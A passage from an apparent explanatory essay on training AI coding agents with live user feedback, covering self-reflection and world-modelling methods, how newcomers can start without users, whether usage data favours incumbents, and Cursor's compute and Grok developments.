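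This method needs no reward, but it needs a way to try several actions from the same point. A benchmark allows this, but trying several bookings with a real airline could leave the customer with several tickets. People also still define good behaviour when they choose the expert recordings. Self-reflection depends on the expert's action being better than the alternatives, and its gains were smaller when the model compared many alternatives, partly because some of them would also have worked.

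World modelling could suit live use better, since logs already record what followed each action and training doesn't require data on the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this on deployment logs. Training a model to predict whole replies and files would also increase the risk that it memorises users' private text.

### What a product without users can do

Live training can't begin until a model is good enough for people to use. People liked the speed of Cursor's early agent Cheetah, for example, but didn't find it capable enough for everyday work. Cursor then built a benchmark from its own repositories and aimed for a version that its developers would choose to use every day.

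A newcomer can follow much the same route by starting with an open model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and building practice environments from public code on GitHub. Cassano says Cursor buys nothing from environment vendors because so much working code is available. Outside programming, a newcomer may have to pay for environments or expert recordings, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it could manage with fewer recordings. Its employees can be its first users, although they will probably be more patient than customers and want different things.

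### Does live learning favour incumbents?

A popular product collects more reactions, which can improve its model and attract more users. Suppose a new company has 1,000 users and an established one has a million, and each user makes 20 requests a day. Detecting the rise in persistence from 30 to 30.68 percent in the earlier example took about 72,000 observations for each of two versions. The new company would need about a week to collect that many. The established company would have enough requests in ten minutes, though it would still have to wait for users to react.

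Extra data has diminishing returns, because the smallest detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. With a thousand times as much data, the incumbent can detect a difference about 32 times smaller, or roughly 0.02 percentage points in this example. An improvement that small is unlikely to win many customers. The extra data matters more for rare problems. If one request in 100,000 concerns a particular software library, the newcomer gets such a request every five days, while the incumbent gets 200 a day.

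A newcomer may still have better data about its own customers. A small company that serves hospitals could learn things about what hospital engineers need that a larger company can't learn from the reactions of a million web developers.

Cursor had plenty of users to supply data, but it said that a lack of computing power was holding it back. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX on model training, it said that each increase in computing power had produced meaningfully more capable models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August, which Cursor (2026) said would give it access to the world's largest fleet of graphics chips. An incumbent with both users and chips will be much harder to catch than one with users alone.

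Cursor has also broadened its training data. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano defended devoting all of Composer's capacity to software engineering, after the host asked whether this went against the bitter lesson, since large general models had overtaken earlier specialised ones at coding. For Grok 4.5, Cursor deliberately added research papers, science problems and other office work to its records of how developers and agents behave. The change suggests that even a company with an unusual amount of coding data saw value in other kinds of data, though Cursor hasn't said that specialisation failed.

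A product's owner can also see things an outside model supplier may not, such as whether an edit is still there a week later. But the owner may need that supplier's models to keep its users. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November and still offers models from other companies. OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November, then extended access temporarily without saying for how long.
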